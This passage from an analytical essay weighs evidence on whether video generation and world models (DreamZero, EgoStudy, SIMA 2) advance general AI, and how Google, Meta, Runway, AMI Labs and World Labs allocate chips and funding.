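| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| One-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the two-armed robot, the rival policies had thousands of hours of earlier robot training before they learned from the same 500 hours as DreamZero. Without that earlier training, they made less than 1% progress on unfamiliar tasks. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because each policy made only 40 attempts. DreamZero succeeded in nine and the runner-up in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

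Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in its generated video, which the robot then followed. If that holds for later models, a company that improves its video generator also improves its robots, which is about the best argument for treating commercial video as research. Ye and colleagues also added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, with no record of movements the robot could copy. Task progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could account for much of the gain.

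Other groups report similar advantages. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues found that their video-based policy, mimic-video, used robot data ten times as efficiently as a vision-language policy. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports that in April 2026 DreamZero had 1,750 points on RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, while π0.5 had 1,622. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of that size means winning about two-thirds of comparisons.

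Nvidia's Cosmos can also become a policy. Cosmos Policy represents the robot's movements as extra frames of video, so the generator can produce them the same way it produces pictures. This avoids the slow search through possible movements that may have held Cosmos back when Meta compared it with V-JEPA 2.

### A closer comparison

DreamZero differs from its rivals in size, training and much else, so its lead can't be credited to video alone. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) made a fairer comparison. It trained a vision-language policy and a world action model for the same number of steps, on the same robot data and the same first-person video of people using their hands. It then trained both further on a set of simulated household tasks and tested each 240 times.

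With 1% of the human video, the vision-language policy succeeded in 38.3% of trials and the world action model in 39.6%. With all of the video, about 1,850 hours, their success rates rose to 43.8% and 45.4%. The final difference is four trials out of 240. The world action model also started from a larger network, with 14 billion parameters compared with 4 billion.

This result falls well short of DreamZero's twofold lead. The two may be compatible, since Yuan and colleagues trained both policies on the tasks they tested, while DreamZero's advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar rooms. But Yuan and colleagues' result is a reason to expect less from video generation when a robot has good data for its job. With more human video, the vision-language policy's movement predictions also improved somewhat more than the world action model's, so a policy can learn from video without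 generating it.

More human video improved predictions of where the wrist should go, but it did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or what the fingers should do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the causes are differences between human and robot hands and errors in estimating hand positions from video.

Generating the future at run time may also be unnecessary. Typical systems that do it take 590 to 800 milliseconds for each short run of movements, compared with about 190 for π0.5. Nvidia describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video in training but skips that step when it acts, and closely matches a slower world action model on simulated tests. *W2A* (2026) goes further, using the video model only as a teacher and discarding it before the robot starts work. Yuan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which robots learned more from human video when the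 network predicted visual features or three-dimensional motion instead of pixels. That result arguably supports LeCun's position, although the network still learned by predicting the future from video.

Nvidia's post concludes that there is no real winner yet between the two kinds of policy and predicts hybrids. It estimates, very roughly, that training a video model the size of Wan and turning it into a policy takes about 51 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, against 7 × 10²¹ for a small vision-language policy built from scratch, though the models differ too much in size for a fair comparison. A laboratory that can download Wan for free has to perform only about 9 × 10²¹ of the 51 × 10²¹ operations itself, so it can have a world action model without running a video business.

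### Whether better robots are more generally intelligent

One view is that learned simulators obviously produce more capable agents. If general intelligence is judged by performance on unfamiliar tasks, then removing a hat from a mannequin without practice is a small piece of it. DreamZero made 85.7% progress on that task. Brockman's computer-based standard for AGI excludes the task by definition, not because of a finding about robots. Simulators are also one way for an agent to acquire the world model that Richens and colleagues proved necessary.

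A gain in one area also isn't general unless it carries over to others, and here the evidence is discouraging. After training on games, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the Gemini model it started from on a programming test, 15.4% lower on contest mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but nearly a fifth of the science score seems a large loss in exchange for learning to play games. However, the losses came from training on games in general, and mixing in more text might have prevented them.

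There is better evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from general training to physical skill. In 2025 Gemini Pro, with no training in games, completed only 7.0% of SIMA 2's tasks, and the team concluded that such competence doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images. A year later OpenAI had dropped Sora-style models from its robotics work because general models such as GPT-6 Astra could do the job. The tasks were different, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they suggest that a general model can pick up a good deal of physical skill while being trained for other things, whereas nobody has yet shown an agent that became better at mathematics or programming by practising in a generated world.

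## How laboratories and investors choose when revenue and capability point different ways

Companies have to decide how many chips to give to video long before anyone can show what video adds to a general model. They base the decision on what they can see sooner, such as revenue, chip supply, investors' enthusiasm and each team's results, and not all of these favour video.

### What an hour on a chip is worth

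A company may drop even a profitable video product because the chips generating clips could be serving programmers instead. Suppose an hour of chip time earns $1 more than it costs when used for video, and $6 more when used for coding help. A company that can rent as many chips as it likes should sell both. If it has a fixed number of chips and enough demand from programmers to keep them all busy, each hour used for video lowers its profit by $5. Sora was losing money when OpenAI closed it, but OpenAI might have closed it even if it had made a small profit.

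The decision also depends on how much of the work a company has already done for other reasons. Suppose a new video generator would cost $100 million to train from scratch and earn $80 million after the cost of serving its users, so it isn't worth training. If the company already has a general model that it can turn into a video generator for $40 million, video is worth adding. Brockman's complaint that Sora sat on a different branch of the tech tree from GPT was partly about this cost.

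Teams also compete for chips by demonstrating what their models can do. Developers of a coding model can count the tests it passes. A video generator produces clips that impress people who know nothing about AI. A latent predictor such as V-JEPA 2 produces lists of numbers, so its developers have to put it in a robot before anyone else can see what it does. These demonstrations can affect which team gets the chips, though they are weak evidence of which model contributes most to general intelligence.

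### Google keeps everything

At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google put the first version of its video model, Omni, into the Gemini app, its film-making tool Flow, and YouTube Shorts (Google, 2026). This gave Omni an existing audience, whereas OpenAI had to build an app and attract people to it.

In the same announcement, Google promoted Gemini 3.5 Flash for its progress in coding and on a test of economically valuable work, and introduced new software for managing teams of AI agents. Google was therefore pursuing both video and the same business as OpenAI and Anthropic.

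Google promised that Omni's videos would be "grounded in Gemini's real-world knowledge". In that account the general model improves the video, whereas Hassabis has emphasised how video can improve the general model. Google's claim also fits the experiments in which text improved pictures more than pictures improved text. Google didn't say in the announcement how much of their networks or training Omni and the other Gemini models share, so we can't tell how much Gemini reduced Omni's cost.

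YouTube alone would be a sufficient reason for Google to build Omni. Genie is better evidence of what Google believes, because its market is less obvious. The Deep View's *How world models became AI's next frontier* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind called Project Genie an "experimental research prototype" when releasing it in January. A company interested only in immediate revenue would probably not have gone on to build Genie 4. But Google may be hedging rather than convinced. It is rich enough to keep the project going in case it turns out to matter, and Waymo, which has the same parent company, uses Genie to test its cars.

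### Meta's products and its research part ways

Meta's product group was offering people AI video while Yann LeCun, one of the company's best-known researchers, was arguing against generating it. When Meta's AI video feed, Vibes, appeared in autumn 2025, Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. Dina reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving after 12 years.

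Meta then put agents first. In June 2026 it appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song to run its AI research. Song wanted agents to be "economically valuable", according to Hale (2026) in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), published in October, describes its latest flagship models as the company's most capable so far and says they are for personal and professional tasks carried out by agents.

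Meta didn't give up video, however. In July, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* announced a new video generator, along with an image generator that draws on Instagram for social context. Two days later, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented a reasoning model for agents and coding, and said that this model and Muse Image together brought the company closer to "personal superintelligence". That statement includes image generation in Meta's long-term plan but doesn't explain how it benefits a reasoning model.

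Fortune (2025) reported that, despite the split, Meta planned to partner with LeCun's new company but not invest in it. Meta could therefore still benefit from latent prediction if it works, while others pay for most of the research.

### A billion dollars before a product

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that it was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment, and that the investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Futurum's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* said the company had about a dozen employees, no product and a research plan that would take years. AMI told investors that it was betting against the usual method. In a statement quoted by Capacity, it repeated LeCun's view that generative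 approaches "do not work well" on much real-world data.

It is tempting to take a billion dollars as a sign that investors think LeCun is right, but they could have a much weaker belief. With the new money included, AMI was worth $4.53 billion. Suppose it will be worth $100 billion if its research succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors then break even if the chance of success is

$$p=\frac{4.53}{100}\approx 4.5\%$$

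They would want a somewhat better chance than that to make up for the long wait and the shares AMI will issue later. Still, someone who thinks LeCun is probably wrong could reasonably have invested. Futurum similarly warns against treating the size of the round as a measure of technical credibility.

World Labs raised money almost as quickly. According to Futurum, it started in 2024 with $230 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The Deep View reports that it raised another $1 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. On September 28 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares, as Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026). The companies expect to complete the sale by the end of the year if regulators approve it. Li will become AMD's chief scientist.

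World Labs (2026) said that moving faster meant growing and "getting closer to the hardware". Even with more than a billion dollars, it chose to join a company that makes chips rather than keep buying them. World Labs doesn't seem to have changed its mind about the science, since Li still says that language alone isn't enough, and the plan is to keep the research team together and release open models.

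AMD's and Nvidia's investments are weak evidence that world models lead to general intelligence. Backing Li makes sense for AMD even if she is wrong about intelligence, because AMD needs customers who want chips for robots and simulated worlds, and a team that can tell it what those chips should do. The same goes for Nvidia, which has invested in AMI and Runway. Li joked after the February round that her friends at Nvidia and AMD would be very happy, and some of the money that chipmakers invest in such companies probably comes back to them as orders.

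The main funding rounds for companies of this kind are:

| Company | Latest round | Valuation | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion | No product; LeCun's research |
| World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 | $5 billion | Marble, a maker of 3D scenes |
| Luma | $900 million, November 2025 | $4 billion | Video and other multimodal models |
| General Intuition | $320 million, June 2026 | $2.3 billion | Research on reasoning about space and time |
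| Runway | $315 million, February 2026 | $5.3 billion | An established video business |

The five rounds total about $3.6 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have together raised nearly $330 billion, according to The Deep View, or about 90 times as much. The comparison is inexact because it sets single rounds against everything the two laboratories have raised, and some of OpenAI's money went to Sora. But it shows that investors as a whole have not abandoned language models for world models.

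### "World model" as a fundraising label

AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that "world model" would be the next buzzword and that within six months every company would use it to raise money. AMI had just raised a billion dollars under the same label, so LeBrun was not a neutral observer. The prediction appears in *李飞飞不等了* (2026), an article that the Chinese technology site TMTPost labels as AI-generated.

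The article also describes Li's classification of world models, published in June. Renderers draw a convincing world, simulators predict what an action would change, and planners choose what to do. According to the article, most of the commercial products are renderers, while investors pay for the promise of planners. This plausibly explains how the "world model" label can raise a company's value without anyone saying anything false.

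Runway is the best case to examine because it sold video before it sold world models. In December 2023, two months before OpenAI presented Sora, Runway announced a long-term research effort in *Introducing General World Models* (2023) and described its video generator Gen-2 as a "very early and limited" world model. That was well before the big funding rounds, so the label can't be only a response to them.

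Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model built on the company's video generator that produces video frame by frame and responds to camera movements or robot commands as it runs. It is therefore an interactive world model in the sense used here, not only in name. Runway released its successor in September 2026. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes how users can type an action for any character or for the scene itself, such as a room flooding with water, and the world continues from there.

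Other uses of the term are looser. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) presents an "Interface World Model", which draws the screen of an app or website frame by frame in response to the user's mouse. The name is technically correct, since the screen is an environment and a click is an action, but a model can learn what happens when somebody presses a button without learning anything about how a cup falls. Runway also suggests training computer-using agents in Solaris, which seems less useful than a simulator for robots because real software is cheap to run and an agent can usually practise on a copy.

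Runway's income still seems to depend heavily on video. TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元* reports that in September the company passed $200 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts. The company didn't say how much came from world models. The customers TMTPost describes are mostly film studios, advertisers and corporate design teams. At a valuation of $5.3 billion, investors were paying about 26 times that revenue, and part of the price was presumably for robotics business that Runway doesn't have yet.

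Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of Runway, told The Deep View that world models were "kind of the only path to AGI in my mind", and that the most important thing for making a great one was a great video model. He may well be right about the second point, since Genie and Cosmos use a similar approach. But Runway has a great video model, so it also has an interest in believing that its work on video and its work on world models belong together.

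The Deep View says that the most important commercial use of world models so far is generating training data for robots and self-driving cars, especially data on accidents that rarely appear in recordings. This business could grow large without bringing general intelligence any closer.

### Commercial pull or technical belief

If companies make these choices for commercial reasons, we would expect them to drop video when it loses money, start talking about world models when investors begin to pay for them, and publish demonstrations rather than controlled comparisons. If they sincerely believe in the technology, we would expect them to have held that view before it was profitable, to keep working on it through losses, and to want to find out whether video improves a general model.

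LeCun fits the second description best. He published his plan in 2022, left a senior job to pursue it, and started a company with nothing to sell. His group has continued to publish methods and results that others can check. His sincerity doesn't make him right, and it doesn't support the case for video generators, which he thinks are a mistake. It is also little evidence of what his investors believe, since they may have invested for a 5% chance of success.

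Beliefs like his have attracted people with no existing product to rebrand. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models.

Runway held its view early, but nobody can observe whether it would continue without revenue, because the video it sells is also the basis of its research. TMTPost reports that HeyGen, another AI video company, reached the same $200 million in recurring revenue as Runway after raising about $74 million, while Runway had raised about $860 million. Runway's extra spending could reflect research it believes in, or just inefficiency.

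Runway offers less evidence of transfer. The newest entries in its *Research Papers* describe GWM Worlds 2, Solaris and a system for animating talking characters. All three concern what the models can generate rather than what a general model gains from learning to generate it.

Google has published more than we would expect if the commercial explanation were right, including SIMA 2's unflattering losses on science and mathematics. But it hasn't published a comparison of Gemini trained with and without video. It may have run one and kept the result from competitors, so its silence isn't evidence that video failed to help.

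Meta looks most like a company following its customers. It kept a video feed and a video generator, lost the leading advocate of latent prediction, and made useful agents its research priority. But its leaders may have concluded from what language models could do by 2026 that agents were also the best scientific choice.

OpenAI's decisions fit either explanation, since it closed the Sora app but at first kept the research behind it.

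Secrecy makes all these judgements harder. Begeek's *World models : le grand flou sur le business* (2026) reported in September that even partners and suppliers of world-model start-ups sometimes don't know exactly what the start-ups are building. Begeek considers the silence strategic, since naming a market early invites competitors, but a company with no clear plan would be just as quiet.

### When revenue favours language models

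Coding assistants and office agents bring in far more money than video does, so laboratories face stronger commercial pressure to build them. That pressure works against video, as when Meta's research chief asks for economically valuable agents or OpenAI moves chips from Sora to coding. People who call video a commercial detour often overlook this and treat language models as the choice a laboratory would make if it cared only about science.

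This pressure could outlast the scientific case for it. Luis Lastras, who directs language technologies at IBM, told The Deep View that much of what businesses could build on current models isn't yet "fully fleshed out". Even if language models stopped becoming more general, companies could keep earning money from them for years, and might devote most of their chips to them for that reason. Language models would then be a detour in the sense used here, provided another use of those chips would improve capability more.

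There is little sign of that so far. Better coding models bring in revenue and also speed up research, so a laboratory would invest heavily in coding in 2026 whether it wanted only revenue or only general intelligence. The popularity of these models is therefore weak evidence of what laboratories believe.

### Whether a detour would be welcome

A few people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI hope that video is a detour. They argue that video can use almost any amount of computing power, that a chip generating video isn't training a system that could escape human control, and that every delay gives safety researchers more time.

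Any one product would delay research only slightly. If a laboratory's research speed is proportional to the number of chips it uses for research, and it moves 5% of those chips to video, a year's work would take 52/0.95 = 54.7 weeks, less than three weeks longer. Competitors that don't make video would not have this delay.

The main objection is that the argument works only if video is a detour. If learning to simulate the world leads to general intelligence, then those chips are speeding up what these people fear. Even if it doesn't, a successful video product can pay for more chips than it uses, which lets the laboratory move faster. A popular app or a profitable line of robots would also give the company more influence, which it could use to resist a pause in AI development.

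Defenders of the argument can reply that language models are the likelier route to general intelligence and that leading laboratories are shorter of chips than of money, so the chips video takes from research may matter more than the revenue it adds. This reply applies better to Sora, which lost money at a company with too few chips, than to Google, which can sell video through its existing products. But even Sora's chips went largely to coding products when it closed, so keeping it open might have delayed research less than these defenders assume.

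Anyone who wants to slow capabilities down could instead ask laboratories to give safety research the chips they would use for video generation. This would cause the same delay, even if video generation turned out to contribute to general intelligence.
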